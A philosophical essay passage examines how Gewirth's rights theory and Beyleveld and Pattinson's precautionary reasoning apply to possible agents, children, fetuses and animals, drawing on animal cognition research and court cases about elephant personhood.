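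The argument is most convincing when it involves only two beings. Suppose a hospital's emergency generator can power either a patient's ventilator or an android that will be destroyed if it shuts down. If the staff power the android and it is a mindless machine, their mistake does more than restrict what they may do, because the patient dies. Beyleveld and Pattinson add that precaution must not conflict with more important requirements of the PGC, but this condition does not help the patient, since she and the android both count as agents with a probability of 1. Step 2 still holds because the staff have not denied that she has rights, but wrongly treating a being as an agent can lead to a real agent's death.

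### Protecting a being that may not be an agent

A dog does not behave like an agent. But if the neighbour's behaviour cannot prove that he is an agent, the dog's behaviour cannot prove that it isn't one, because it might be an agent that is unable to show it. Beyleveld and Pattinson conclude that agents owe such a being duties of protection in proportion to the evidence that it is an agent. For a dog, agents should act on a probability of agency between 0 and 1. A being's moral status is the weight of the duties that agents owe it, so moral status rises with this probability.

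The dog is owed duties of protection instead of having rights because it cannot clearly waive anything. When a dog struggles against a vaccination, the vet cannot tell whether it is refusing in the sense that would release her from a duty, so she does what would normally protect it. Beyleveld and Pattinson admit that such protection is unavoidably paternalistic and conflicts with what the dog would be entitled to if it were an agent. The vet protects the dog because it may be an agent, but if it is one, she may be overriding its refusal. She can therefore only reduce the risk of wronging an agent, whereas the sceptic can eliminate that risk with her neighbour.

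Beyleveld charged Gewirth with the fallacy of disparateness for ending up with protections that nobody can waive, yet Beyleveld's own account has the same result. He replies that he gives them to a different kind of being. Gewirth gives them to beings that are not agents, as a smaller quantity of an agent's rights. Beyleveld gives them to dogs or fetuses because they might be agents, in which case they would have full rights but be unable to exercise them. Similarly, someone who guards an unconscious stranger does so for the sake of rights that the stranger cannot use at the moment but still has in full.

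Sometimes an agent cannot protect two beings at once. Beyleveld and Pattinson say that if the agent would fail either one in the same way, it should protect the one more likely to be an agent. A zookeeper who can rescue only a chimpanzee or a sheep from a fire should rescue the chimpanzee, because it is more likely to be an agent.

Beyleveld applies a fuller version of this to abortion. The risk to each party depends on how likely the party is to be an agent, how severe the harm would be if it were one, and how likely the harm is. Suppose that without an abortion a woman will almost certainly die and the fetus will almost certainly live, and that with an abortion the reverse is true. The harm to each would be equally severe if both were agents, and it is equally likely, so only the probability of agency differs. That probability is 1 for the woman and far lower for the fetus, so the abortion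 must go ahead unless she chooses otherwise.

If continuing the pregnancy would leave the woman blind but alive, she is still more probably an agent, but the fetus would suffer the greater harm if aborted. Weighing the probability of agency against the severity of harm requires a common scale, and Beyleveld was not sure anyone could supply one. He asks whether a catastrophic harm with a tiny probability is on a par with a small harm that is nearly certain, but does not have an answer.

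### Four levels of behaviour

In their reply to Søren Holm and John Coggon, who had criticised the theory in *A Cautionary Note against "Precautionary Reasoning" in Action Guiding Morality* (2009), Beyleveld and Pattinson distinguish four levels of behaviour:

| Level | Examples | What agents can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clearly behaves like an agent | Ordinary adult humans; robots as sophisticated as those in *Blade Runner* | Grant it all the generic rights and hold it to the matching duties |
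| 2. May or may not behave like an agent | Young children starting to communicate; dolphins, whales, non-human primates, some birds | Protect its interests; it is unclear whether it can have rights or duties |
| 3. Has some of an agent's behaviour but clearly not enough | Dogs, pigs, earthworms, plants, bacteria; computers with some self-regulating functions | Protect its interests, without granting rights |
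| 4. Has none of an agent's behaviour | Rocks | Nothing, since nobody can say what would protect it |

The second level adds doubt about whether dolphins pursue purposes for reasons. Biologists might settle that question, and if dolphins clearly behaved that way, agents would owe them full rights. But biology could not remove the deeper doubt about whether a dolphin has a mind, which applies to the neighbour as well.

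Beyleveld and Pattinson put both dogs and bacteria in the third level because neither behaves like an agent, but they allow for large differences within it. A dog wants things and learns from experience, while bacteria, on Beyleveld and Pattinson's understanding of the science, show only the patterned behaviour common to all living things. Embryos, babies and people in a persistent vegetative state fit no level neatly, because their claim to protection depends partly on what they may become or once were.

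### Does a possible agent always lose?

Holm and Coggon thought the protection was worthless in practice. They argued that the rights of an ostensible agent override the interests of a possible agent whenever the two conflict. They doubted, for example, that a fair allocation of resources would favour a patient in a persistent vegetative state over someone who cannot get dialysis or find a dentist.

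Beyleveld and Pattinson accept the point where the same interest is at stake on both sides, as when one life competes with another. Where the interests differ, they would multiply the importance of each interest by the moral status of the being that has it and compare the results. Gewirth had left open whether to combine status and importance in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying alive has an importance of 100 and routine dental care an importance of 2. If the patient's status is 0.05, keeping him alive scores 5 and outweighs one person's dental care, which scores 2. If his status is 0.01, keeping him alive scores 1 and the dental care takes priority.

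So a possible agent need not always lose, and Holm and Coggon were wrong about that. But the example shows how little the method can settle, since nobody knows whether 0.05 or 0.01 is closer to the truth. Beyleveld and Pattinson say that a chimpanzee clearly has a higher status than a human embryo, but that they cannot say how much higher. They add that they never claimed to have a precise tool.

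Bacteria give another reason to doubt the multiplication. Washing kills many of them, and if their tiny scores add up, enough bacteria would outweigh a person's interest in being clean. Beyleveld and Pattinson avoid this by letting any generic interest of an ostensible agent override those of bacteria, though they would still forbid killing bacteria on a whim. They argue that someone who had to protect bacteria could hardly exercise any of her own rights, and that the proof of the PGC depends on her claiming those rights. This is a sensible reply, but it replaces multiplication with a fixed priority. Holm and Coggon are therefore right about bacteria, and Beyleveld and Pattinson do not specify how far up the third level the priority extends.

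### Is a bare possibility enough?

Holm and Coggon also objected that it is not enough for a being's agency to be logically possible. They said we need "real uncertainty" before we have to take the possibility seriously, because otherwise we'll struggle to work out what serves the interests of a brick.

Beyleveld and Pattinson reply that precaution requires an agent to do only what it can meaningfully do. Nobody has any idea what would be good or bad for a brick, so a brick gets no protection. But we know what it is for an embryo to die, whether or not the embryo is an agent. Whether a computer gets protection depends on what it can do, and one that behaved like the talking car in the television series *Knight Rider* would have a serious claim to be an ostensible agent. This reply explains why precaution does not protect bricks, but not why a remote possibility of agency should matter to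 someone who simply believes that dogs are not agents.

This is harder to explain in light of *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, a paper on regulating new technologies that Beyleveld wrote with the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. They describe a man who hears that his girlfriend's train has crashed. His fear that she is hurt lasts only while he neither believes nor disbelieves that she is. They think it is irrational to try to prevent an outcome that one believes will not happen anyway. By the same reasoning, a vet who believes that dogs are not agents has nothing to guard against, unless she ought to suspend that belief. They also accept that evidence can justify a belief without being conclusive, so the lack of proof is not by itself a reason for her to suspend it.

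Beyleveld and Pattinson can answer that the vet has no evidence. They say that talk of "real uncertainty" begs the question against a sceptic about other minds, because an agent knows no more about whether a chimpanzee is an agent than about whether a rock is. On that view, the vet has no grounds for believing that dogs are not agents. But if she knows equally little about every being, it is hard to see why she should treat the dog better than an earthworm.

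### Agency is all or nothing

Holm and Coggon's best objection was that a being either is an agent or is not, and that assessing its behaviour does not change its chances of being one.

Beyleveld and Pattinson agree that behaviour has no bearing on the objective probability that a being is an agent. Their "probability under precaution" is a device for deciding how to act, and it depends on how many of a being's interests others can recognise and protect. A dog needs food and company and can feel pain, so there are many ways to protect it, while there are very few ways to protect a bacterium.

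This gives agents more duties to the dog but does not give each duty more weight. The zookeeper knows what it would be for the chimpanzee or the sheep to burn to death, and she could protect either from it. If the chimpanzee is no more likely than the sheep to be an agent in the ordinary sense, rescuing it instead of the sheep does not reduce the risk of abandoning an agent, and reducing that risk was her only reason to choose it.

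Beyleveld and Pattinson also argue that because an agent must take the full set of agent-like behaviour as sufficient evidence of agency, it must take part of the set as some evidence. But partial evidence can also count against a conclusion. A suspect whose fingerprint matches the one at the scene in most places but clearly differs in one is ruled out. Similarly, the behaviour of a healthy dog that never acts on a reason might count against its being an agent. Beyleveld and Pattinson would reply that an agent locked inside a dog would behave exactly like this. That is true, but it is equally true of an agent locked inside an earthworm, so the reply gives no more reason to think a dog is an agent than to think an earthworm is.

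The simplest repair would be to give up the radical scepticism and treat behaviour as ordinary, fallible evidence about minds. The zookeeper would then have a good reason to choose the chimpanzee. Dolphins and three-year-olds would keep much of their protection, because there is real doubt about whether they are agents. But most people would put the probability that a sheep or an early fetus is an agent very close to zero, so they would owe it little protection.

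Coggon's *Minding the Epistemic Gap* (2025) responds to a recent book in which Pattinson defends the theory again. It argues that the problem of other minds is a mistaken starting point, given the claims about knowledge that Pattinson goes on to make. Beyleveld and Pattinson (2025), in *Moral Precaution and the Limits of Knowledge*, reply that Coggon has not fully appreciated his own assumptions. They think writers on bioethics commonly assume that everyone can easily recognise most humans as having moral status, an assumption they say the PGC does not need. They may be right that the sceptic needs an answer, but their answer supports full rights for ostensible agents much better than it supports a graded status for everything else.

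### What varies on each account

Beyleveld and Pattinson expect their account to have much the same practical results as Gewirth's. The abilities that bring a being closer to agency on his view also make it more likely to be an agent on theirs, when the being displays them. The two accounts would give different results if agents could be certain who is an agent.

Suppose someone invented a perfectly reliable test for an agent's mind, which those who argue from uncertainty think is impossible, and a dog failed it. On Gewirth's view, the dog would keep its share of the rights because it would still have some of an agent's abilities. On the uncertainty view, it would lose all protection except what follows from agents' duties to one another, such as consideration for its owner's feelings. On the same view, a three-year-old who passed the test would have the generic rights in full, and her parents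 could no longer use doubt about her agency to justify overriding her refusals.

It follows that someone who tortures a dog that is not in fact an agent takes a risk that the PGC forbids, but does not wrong the dog. Many people will think that the torture is wrong but that this is the wrong explanation, since the dog's pain seems to matter whether or not the dog might be able to reason. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) starts from uncertainty about sentience, the capacity to feel. He asks whether we should treat a being that may be sentient as if it were, or multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. He finds both more plausible than a principle that lets us treat it as non-sentient. Beyleveld and Pattinson in effect use the first method for ostensible agents and something like the second for all other beings, but they apply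 them to uncertainty about agency. They cannot easily start from sentience as Sebo does, because Gewirth's proof gives an agent no reason to grant rights to a being just because it can feel.

Unlike Gewirth's rule about units, their account also sets an upper limit on rights. Nothing can be more than certainly an agent, so an agent far more capable than any human would have no greater rights than a human. But human rights would then depend on whether that agent recognised humans as agents from their behaviour.

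## What is owed to children and to beings that may become agents?

A four-year-old girl has an infection in the bone behind her ear that antibiotics have failed to clear. Without an operation she will probably lose the hearing in that ear, and the infection could spread to her brain and kill her. She refuses the operation because the anaesthetist's mask frightens her. Most people think the surgeon should operate anyway, but there are several explanations of why, and they differ in what they require of him.

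One explanation appeals to what she can do now. She has purposes, such as getting home to her toys, and some control over how she pursues them. The principle of proportionality gives her partial rights for these abilities, and precaution protects her because they are some evidence that she is an agent. Either way, the surgeon should treat the infection. But suppose the man in the next bed has a disability that leaves him with a four-year-old's understanding and no prospect of more. If only present abilities matter, the surgeon owes both patients the same. Many people will think that is right, but it doesn't take into account that the girl will also need her hearing for purposes she has not yet thought of.

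### The agent she will later be

At thirty, the girl will be an agent with full generic rights. If a careless surgeon damages her ear today, he harms the woman she will become, although the girl is not yet an agent. Beyleveld applies this reasoning to a pregnant woman who smokes. Even if her fetus has no moral status of its own, the smoke may injure the agent that the fetus will become, and she owes that future agent some care.

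This argument gives the girl's parents a good reason to save her hearing but no reason to save her life. If she dies at four, there will never be a woman of thirty whose rights they have violated. Beyleveld accepts this limit in the case of the fetus, where the argument applies only if the mother intends to raise the child to agency and does not by itself forbid her to end the pregnancy. Applied to the girl, it would mean that parents who refused the operation wronged her if she survived with a deaf ear, but not if she died. Any duty to keep her alive therefore needs some other basis, and this argument can only add to that duty.

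### Does potential count by itself?

The German philosopher Klaus Steigleder, who has developed Gewirth's theory, thinks that the girl's potential is such a basis. In a 1998 essay that Beyleveld quotes, Steigleder argues that an agent must attribute dignity to herself because she is an agent, so agency has the highest significance for her. If she meets a being that she knows can become an agent, she has to see a morally relevant connection between that being and herself. He says it would be inconsistent to give agency the highest significance and the potential for it none.

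Beyleveld replies that Steigleder does not explain where the inconsistency lies, and that there cannot be one. On Gewirth's method, an agent contradicts herself only if she denies something that her own agency commits her to. Being a mere potential agent, one that can become an agent but is not one yet, is neither a necessary nor a contingent property of hers, because no agent can have it. So if she denies that mere potential agents have any moral status, she is not making a claim about herself and does not contradict herself.

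Every adult was once a child and would not be an agent now if nobody had looked after her. She can be glad of that care, but Gewirth's proof does not commit her to thinking that anyone owed it to her. The goods that the proof requires her to demand are those she needs for her purposes. Nobody can now take away the care she received at four, so she has nothing left to demand.

Steigleder could still say that it is odd to value agency above everything and be indifferent to where it comes from, since a gardener who values roses looks after seedlings. But the gardener wants more roses, whereas the PGC requires an agent to respect the agents that exist, and she need not want more of them. Beyleveld seems to me right about what the proof can show, though an agent may care about children for reasons outside the proof.

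Andersson (2007), in *The Positive and Negative Rights of Pre-Natal Organisms and Infants/Children*, gives potential more importance than Steigleder does. In her libertarian theory, adults have rights against interference but no general right to help. She argues that a potential agent has the full right not to be killed or harmed from conception, and also a right to whatever it needs to become autonomous. The right to help rests on vulnerability, since a child, unlike an adult, has not had the chance to insure herself against misfortune. It therefore shrinks as she grows up, while her right against harm stays the same. On this view the surgeon and the parents owe the girl her operation, but nobody would necessarily owe one to her mother.

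Andersson's main argument compares a fetus with a sleeping adult. Gewirth had counted a sleeper as an agent because she "already has the proximate abilities" needed for action. Andersson objects that the sleeper, like the fetus, cannot act now, even if nothing outside her prevents it, but will act later if all goes well. Andersson concludes that potential must be what protects the sleeper. Since Andersson thinks that a being either has potential or lacks it, she sees no reason to give the fetus less of a right.

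I doubt that sleeping agents are comparable to fetuses and newborns. A sleeping pianist can play the piano in a sense in which a musical couple's newborn cannot, because she has only to wake up, while the baby has years of learning ahead. Gewirth's proof also gives agents a particular reason to protect sleepers. An agent who has purposes for tomorrow and must sleep tonight has to claim that others may not kill him while he sleeps. He has no such reason to claim protection for fetuses, because he will never be one again.

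A theory that protects potential agents must also say which beings have that potential. Michael Tooley had objected that, with enough technology, someone could turn almost any heap of matter into a person. Andersson answers that an organism is a potential agent only if its own genetic code mainly determines its development towards autonomy, given food and safety. She is less sure about a child with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that causes mental disability unless the child keeps to a special diet. She is inclined to count such a child as a potential agent. She also considers a computer with built-in instructions that would make it self-aware if nobody interfered. She does not find it counterintuitive that such a machine would have rights, though she limits her argument to organisms.

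### The fetus

Gewirth gives a fetus a minimal right to well-being that grows stronger during pregnancy, but as Beyleveld points out, he does not elaborate on its basis. It is therefore unclear what increases as the pregnancy advances, since the fetus has the potential to become an agent from the start and, on Gewirth's own account, has no purposes at any stage.

Andersson's *Challenging the principle of proportionality* distinguishes two things that might bring a being closer to agency: the physical constitution that agency requires, which a fetus builds up steadily, and actual mental capacity. She argues that it is far more problematic to count the physical constitution. One reason is that, although a human agent needs a heart and lungs in order to act, it would be strange if growing lungs gave a fetus a greater right to life. If only mental capacity counts, she argues, a fetus's level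 of development makes no difference to its rights before at least the twentieth week of pregnancy. She suggests that the argument also applies after that point, but urges caution about more developed fetuses.

If she is correct, Gewirth cannot say that a fetus of eighteen weeks has a weightier right than one of eight weeks. Her conclusion leaves open how weighty the right is in either case. Someone who thinks that potential counts for nothing could say that neither fetus has any rights, and someone who accepts her earlier article could say that both have a full right not to be killed.

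Beyleveld defends what he calls the "compromise" position, on which an embryo's moral status is minimal at first, grows during pregnancy and becomes full only at birth or afterwards. The rival "pro-life" view is that an embryo has an adult's full moral status from conception, and the rival "pro-choice" view is that it has no status of its own until birth or later. He thinks that Gewirth and Steigleder reached roughly the compromise position for the wrong reasons, and he bases it instead on the possibility that the fetus is already an agent.

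This possibility lets him use both kinds of development that Andersson distinguishes. A growing brain and nervous system give the fetus no rights in themselves, but they are relevant to judging how close it is to behaving like an agent. Beyleveld also treats potential as evidence. If two beings behave alike but only one seems likely to develop into an agent, agents must take more seriously the possibility that this one is already an agent. So he would give the girl somewhat more protection than the man in the next bed. If the fetus is an agent, something is preventing it from showing this, and agents should let it develop the ability to do so.

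The weak point is the step from what a being will become to what it may be now. The fact that a caterpillar will fly in a month is no evidence that it can fly today. Beyleveld considers a similar worry, that nobody remembers being an agent in the womb, and answers that birth might cause amnesia. He adds that the story need only be possible, not plausible. But one could tell such a story about an earthworm as easily as about a fetus. He does say that the stories become less "elaborate and fanciful" as a fetus comes closer to behaving like an agent, which is a reason to treat its behaviour, but not its potential, as evidence of agency.

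In practice, his compromise more often requires people to justify an act than prohibits it. Parents do not own an embryo and need a justification for harming it. Clinics may discard surplus embryos from fertility treatment, or use them in research, if this is necessary to spare women the harm of childlessness. He admits that the theory allows legal systems to set different limits.

### Why the girl's refusal does not settle the matter

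The grounds for protecting the girl favour the operation, but she has refused it. Whether others must accept her refusal depends on her decisional competence, which is her ability to make this particular decision for herself. Bielby (2008), in *Gewirth's Theory of Agency Rights*, explains that under the PGC, others may override someone's choice for her own good only if they have reason to doubt that she meets the emotional and cognitive conditions of voluntary choice, and then only to prevent basic harm that she does not intend.

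Suppose the girl's mother had the same infection and refused the same operation. If she understood that she might die and was not delirious or panicking, the surgeon would have to accept her refusal, however foolish he thought it. He could not treat the refusal itself as proof that she was incompetent. Bielby thinks that when such choices trouble us, it is probably because we are unsure whether the person is competent, not because we are entitled to object to her choice.

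The daughter's refusal is different because she has chosen only to avoid the mask, and knows little about the risk of death or deafness. If the surgeon obeyed her, she would suffer a basic harm that she never intended. Her right to freedom protects informed control over her life, which she lacks in this matter. She needs life and hearing whether or not she understands that need, so her lack of knowledge limits her freedom without reducing her claim to well-being. Wrongly leaving her alone would also be a worse mistake than operating unnecessarily, because it could take away every later choice, while an unnecessary operation would put her through a frightening day and some pain.

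Bielby's rule is too narrow for children if it covers only basic harm, because school provides an additive good and a child who misses it does not lose her life or health. But Bielby also allows interference to protect other kinds of well-being when a person's freedom is compromised "in the relevant respect". Parents need this wider permission, because a six-year-old cannot judge what it would mean never to learn to read.

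The same reasoning limits what the parents may do. They can override the girl because she does not understand this decision, so they lose that permission once she does. At four she can decide which toy to take into the operating theatre and perhaps which arm the needle goes into. At nine she may be able to weigh a painful treatment against a small loss of hearing but still find it hard to grasp the risk of death. By fifteen she may understand the operation as well as her mother does, and her parents would then need a better reason than her age to override her.

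Adults must also help her reach that point. Bielby derives from the PGC a duty to help people understand what they are consenting to, because the right to freedom includes a right to relevant knowledge. The help has to suit the person's stage of development, and others owe her a sincere attempt even if she does not understand. The surgeon should therefore show the girl the mask and tell her truthfully what it does, although he will operate whatever she says. Without this duty, parents could hold on to their authority for as long as they liked by keeping her ignorant.

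### When guardianship is legitimate

Beyleveld observes that if we knew an embryo to be an agent, its parents would be its guardians and not its owners. The girl's parents are her guardians in this sense. From what the PGC says about freedom, well-being and help, a guardian's authority over a child seems to be legitimate only under the following conditions:

- The child cannot make the decision at issue. It is not enough that the guardian would make it better. The surgeon knows far more about ears than the girl's mother does, and he still needs the mother's consent before he operates on hers.
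- The guardian acts for the sake of the child's own freedom and well-being. Parents who agree to the operation are not waiving their daughter's rights, and they could not agree to a harmful one for their own profit.
- The guardian interferes no more than the child's protection requires. If another course of antibiotics would work as safely, the parents should not force surgery on her.
- The guardian helps the child to understand the decision and to become able to make such decisions herself.
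- The authority ends as she becomes able to decide, sooner for clothes and friends than for surgery.
- Other people can check what the guardian does and replace a guardian who fails the child.

The man in the next bed may never be able to decide about an operation, so his guardian's authority over such decisions may last his whole life. Lifelong authority can be legitimate if people have seriously tried to help him decide and failed. His guardian still has no authority over what he can already decide, such as what to eat and whom to see.

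## What is owed to animals?

A guardian can help a child, and sometimes a disabled adult, become able to make a decision. Nobody can do this for a rabbit, so what people owe it has to depend on what it is already like. In a brief discussion in *Reason and Morality*, Gewirth says that animals have some rights because they have some purposiveness. A rabbit looks for food and runs from foxes, though it cannot ask itself whether its aims are worth having. By the principle of proportionality, it has a claim to well-being, but a smaller one than an agent's, and human claims prevail when the two conflict.

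Gewirth holds that a fetus has no purposes, so on his account a grown rabbit should have a stronger claim than a fetus in the early weeks of pregnancy. He could avoid this result only by giving great weight to the fetus's potential, which his proof does not support.

### A rabbit for the pot

Suppose a man keeps rabbits and wants to kill one for a stew. If there is a famine and he has nothing else to eat, his life and the rabbit's are both at stake. He may kill it, because each could lose the same good, life, and he has the larger share of the right to it.

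Suppose a man who has bread and beans in the cupboard wants to kill a rabbit for dinner. Sparing the rabbit would save its life and deprive him of only one of many possible dinners. If "humans prevail" means that any human purpose overrides any animal claim, he may still kill it. But every action has a purpose in Gewirth's sense, even burning a rabbit alive for fun, so on this reading the rabbit's right would not rule out any human action.

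Gewirth must therefore mean something narrower, perhaps that the generic rights of humans always take priority over those of animals. The man could then kill the rabbit to stay healthy, or to earn a living if he had no other way. He might object that a duty to spare it takes away some of his freedom, to which he has a generic right. But someone who may not kill a rabbit for its flavour controls his own life almost as fully as before. If every restriction counted as a loss of generic freedom, the person with the matches could make the same objection.

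Beyleveld and Pattinson similarly hold that nobody may kill bacteria on a mere whim, and a rabbit should have at least that much protection. But almost any whim can be connected to additive well-being, which for Gewirth includes self-esteem. The man may be proud of his stew, for instance. It seems fair to ask whether he could get the same good without killing anything, and he could do so by learning to cook beans well.

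On a still narrower reading, humans prevail only when comparable goods are at stake, so an animal's life would outweigh a modest loss of human income or comfort. This would condemn most livestock farming wherever people can live well without meat. One might object by citing Beyleveld's remark about laws that protect fetuses "or any other being" because a majority wants them to. He says that such laws may not override the conflicting generic rights of agents who do not consent, since being an agent is sufficient for the highest moral status. But he is discussing protections that people choose to grant, whereas Gewirth thinks the rabbit has a claim whether or not anyone grants it one. The highest status also need not win every conflict, since the man can have a higher status than the rabbit and still have much less at stake.

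Gewirth's principle therefore rules out killing on a whim, but does not settle whether a farmer's profit is a good enough reason.

### Pluhar's case for equal rights

In *Beyond Prejudice* (1995), Evelyn Pluhar defends a much stronger conclusion. She thinks that any being that can feel and care about what happens to it is morally significant, and that Gewirth's own reasoning implies that every such being has basic rights, including a right to life.

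In his reply to Morris, Gewirth based equal rights on having purposes that one wants to fulfil, which does not come in degrees. But a rabbit also has purposes that it wants to fulfil. The burglar needs to be able to reflect to work through Gewirth's proof, but reflection is not part of the reason he gives for having rights. If having purposes is his reason, it is hard to see why the rabbit should get only a fraction of the burglar's rights.

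Gewirth would have to answer that "purposes" means purposes an agent has chosen and thinks worth pursuing. Beyleveld's objection to Pluhar relies on the same sense. Pluhar could reply that the rabbit doesn't have to judge anything, because the burglar judges on its behalf once he sees what his own claim is based on. But the burglar doesn't have to say that his claim is based on wanting rather than choosing, since he does both for as long as he is an agent.

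Dementia seems to give Pluhar a better argument. The burglar will never be an infant again, but he may one day be unable to reflect and still be able to feel hungry and frightened. He has good reason to demand now that nobody mistreat him then, and the only basis for that demand that will still apply to him is that he will care what happens to him, as a rabbit does. But he could also make the demand as an agent with plans for his own old age, just as he might demand that others carry out his will after he dies. That demand would protect former agents but not rabbits. So Pluhar shows that an agent can consistently extend equal rights to animals, and perhaps that doing so would be generous, but not that an agent who refuses contradicts himself.

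Equal rights also have consequences that are hard to accept. If a rabbit's right to life equals a child's, then someone who can rescue either one child or two rabbits from a burning house would seem to have a reason to rescue the rabbits. Moore (2002), in *The Unequal Case for Animal Rights*, rejects Pluhar's view because of such consequences. He argues that moral agents and moral patients (beings that have no duties but can be wronged) have unequal rights. Crittenden (2011), in *Pluhar's Perfectionism*, argues that Pluhar's ethic is not really equal either and that it ranks lives in a way she officially rejects.

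### A man and an animal with the same abilities

Pluhar's book revolves around an argument that does not depend on Gewirth. Philosophers call it the argument from marginal cases. In a review, Times Higher Education's *Take note of the margins* (1996), the philosopher Michael Lacewing quotes it in full. In substance, it runs:

1. Beings that are alike in every important morally relevant respect matter equally.
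2. Some animals are like some humans in all these respects, for example humans with very severe mental disabilities.
3. So these animals matter as much as anyone can if, and only if, these humans do.

The conclusion is conditional, so someone who accepts it can either raise the animals to the level of the humans or lower the humans to the level of the animals. Pluhar raises the animals, but she does not accuse those who reserve basic rights for "full persons" of inconsistency, because they can lower the humans instead. Lacewing calls their view frightening rather than inconsistent.

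Gewirth's principle already treats like cases alike. If a disabled man and a chimpanzee had the same practical abilities, it would give them the same share of the generic rights, so Gewirth could not allow painful experiments on the chimpanzee and forbid them on the man. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Wetlesen reaches a similar view without Gewirth's proof. He gives all moral agents equal status and gives other living things a status that rises with their similarity to moral agents, but he thinks the argument from marginal cases is flawed.

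People who want to rank the man above the chimpanzee usually look for a relevant difference between them. One suggested difference is that experiments on disabled people would frighten everyone who might become disabled and distress their families. Pluhar answers that secrecy, and rules protecting anyone who had once been a full person, could easily prevent this fear and distress. Lacewing calls this answer "simply naive", and he is right that such secrets tend to come out. But his reply makes the man's protection depend on other people's feelings, as Beyleveld's derivative reasons did for infants.

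Beyleveld and Pattinson can offer a better way to distinguish the man from a dog. They think a being is more likely to be an agent if members of its species typically develop the behaviour of agents. There is some evidence for applying this to the man. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2006) scanned the brain of a young woman who had shown no sign of awareness since a road accident. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis, her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers doing the same. Doctors have found agency in people who seemed unaware, but nobody has found it in a dog. This justifies extra care whenever a person's condition is poorly understood, but much less when doctors know exactly which abilities a disability has removed.

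Holm and Coggon suspected Beyleveld and Pattinson of a bias towards humans because they did not count many animals as ostensible agents. Beyleveld and Pattinson reply that a dog does not qualify because it does not act for reasons, not because it lacks human language, and that whether a dog does so is largely a question for science.

### Numbers for animal minds

The American lawyer Steven Wise (1950–2024) tried to answer the scientific question well enough for a judge to use the answer. In *Drawing the Line* (2002), he argued that basic legal rights should follow from "practical autonomy". An animal has it if it can want things, intentionally try to get them, and has enough sense of self to understand, even dimly, that it is the one who wants and tries. Practical autonomy requires less than Gewirth's agency, because an animal could have it without ever reflecting on whether its wants were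 good.

Wise gave each animal an autonomy value between 0 and 1, with 1 for a normal human adult:

| Animal | Value |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee, bonobo | 0.98 |
| Gorilla (Koko) | 0.95 |
| Orangutan (Chantek) | 0.93 |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 0.90 |
| African grey parrot (Alex) | 0.78 |
| African elephant | 0.75 |
| Dog (Marbury, Wise's own) | 0.68 |
| Honeybee | 0.59 |

He thought that animals scoring 0.90 or above clearly had enough autonomy for basic liberty rights, such as a right not to be imprisoned or experimented on. Below that, the answer depended on how cautious a judge ought to be. Assuming moderate caution, he put the cut-off at 0.70, which included the parrot and the elephant but narrowly excluded his dog.

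Wise set these values without a formula. He read the research, visited scientists and some of the animals, and judged how strong the evidence was. He gave considerable weight to self-recognition in a mirror, since it suggests a sense of self. When he wrote, there was no good evidence that elephants could do it. Then Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-Recognition in an Asian Elephant*, put marks on the heads of three elephants at the Bronx Zoo, and one of them, Happy, used a mirror to find hers. Wise would presumably have had to raise the score for elephants, even though elephants had not changed.

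Wise's scale could measure either how much autonomy an animal has or how confident we should be that it has practical autonomy at all. On the first reading, a honeybee's 0.59 would mean that it had 59 per cent of a human's autonomy, and proportional rights would give it more than half of a person's protection, which few people would accept. The second reading makes better sense of the values and fits Wise's appeal to caution. It also makes his numbers closer to Beyleveld and Pattinson's probabilities than to Gewirth's degrees.

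Wise did use degrees elsewhere in his argument. He noted that courts already give rights to people who lack full autonomy. Such a person might have fewer rights than other adults, or narrower ones, or part of a right, such as a claim to bodily integrity without the power to waive it. A dog that missed the cut-off might have similarly limited rights. Beyleveld and Pattinson would say that an unwaivable claim is not part of a generic right, but a judge need only treat dogs consistently with disabled people, without deriving dogs' rights from their purposes.

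### What a raven can plan

Scores like these depend on experiments, and research on planning shows that the same behaviour can be interpreted in very different ways. Planning matters for Gewirth's scale because someone who plans controls her present actions for the sake of a purpose she will have later.

In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call taught five bonobos and five orangutans to get food from an apparatus with a suitable tool. They then blocked the apparatus and left out two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones. After a few minutes the apes had to leave, and anything they left behind was removed. An hour later they could return and use the apparatus. They took suitable tools and brought them back more often than chance would predict, and some did so after a wait of 14 hours. In a commentary, Thomas Suddendorf objected that the apes may have wanted the food when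 they chose the tools. The experiment did not show that apes can provide for a hunger they do not yet feel, as a person does when shopping after a large lunch.

*Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reports experiments with five ravens. The birds learned to open a box of food by dropping a particular stone into a tube. Later, with the box out of sight, the experimenters offered them the stone among several useless objects, then brought the box back after 15 minutes. The ravens used the stone to open the box in 86 per cent of cases. In a second task they had to choose a token that they could later exchange for food, and they succeeded in 78 per cent of cases. They also did well after a wait of 17 hours, and often chose the stone over a smaller, immediate food reward.

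Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017), in *Flexible Planning in Ravens?*, pointed out that the birds had already received food many times after handling the stone and the token, and never after handling the useless objects. A raven could choose the stone because it had come to value it, without thinking of the box. Lind (2018), in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, tested this idea with a computer model that learned only which objects and actions had led to rewards. The model could not represent the future, but it reproduced the main results for the apes and the ravens.

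The criticism shows that these experiments cannot distinguish planning from a well-trained preference, but ravens may still be able to plan. On a scale of agency where an adult human scores 100, a bird that foresees the box might score 50 and a bird that just likes the stone 15, and both would pick it up. Even the higher score would reflect only control and foresight, since neither experiment tested whether a raven can reconsider what it wants. Beyleveld and Pattinson are right to class some birds as beings whose agency is uncertain.

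### Elephants in court

Wise also founded the Nonhuman Rights Project, which asked American courts to release particular animals through habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court decides whether someone's imprisonment is lawful. Its best-known client was Happy, the elephant who had recognised herself in the mirror.

In 2022, the New York Court of Appeals ruled against her by five to two in *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny*. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion. But it held that an animal's autonomy, intelligence or emotion does not determine whether it can use habeas corpus, because the procedure protects people's liberty because they are human. The majority also worried that recognizing animals as legal persons would disrupt farming, medical research and property law. In dissent, Judge Rowan Wilson replied that courts had used habeas corpus to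 help enslaved people and others whom the law then did not treat as full persons.

The Colorado Supreme Court reached the same result in January 2025, in a case about five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. State law gives the remedy to a "person", and the court unanimously held that an elephant is not one, however sophisticated its mind or social life.

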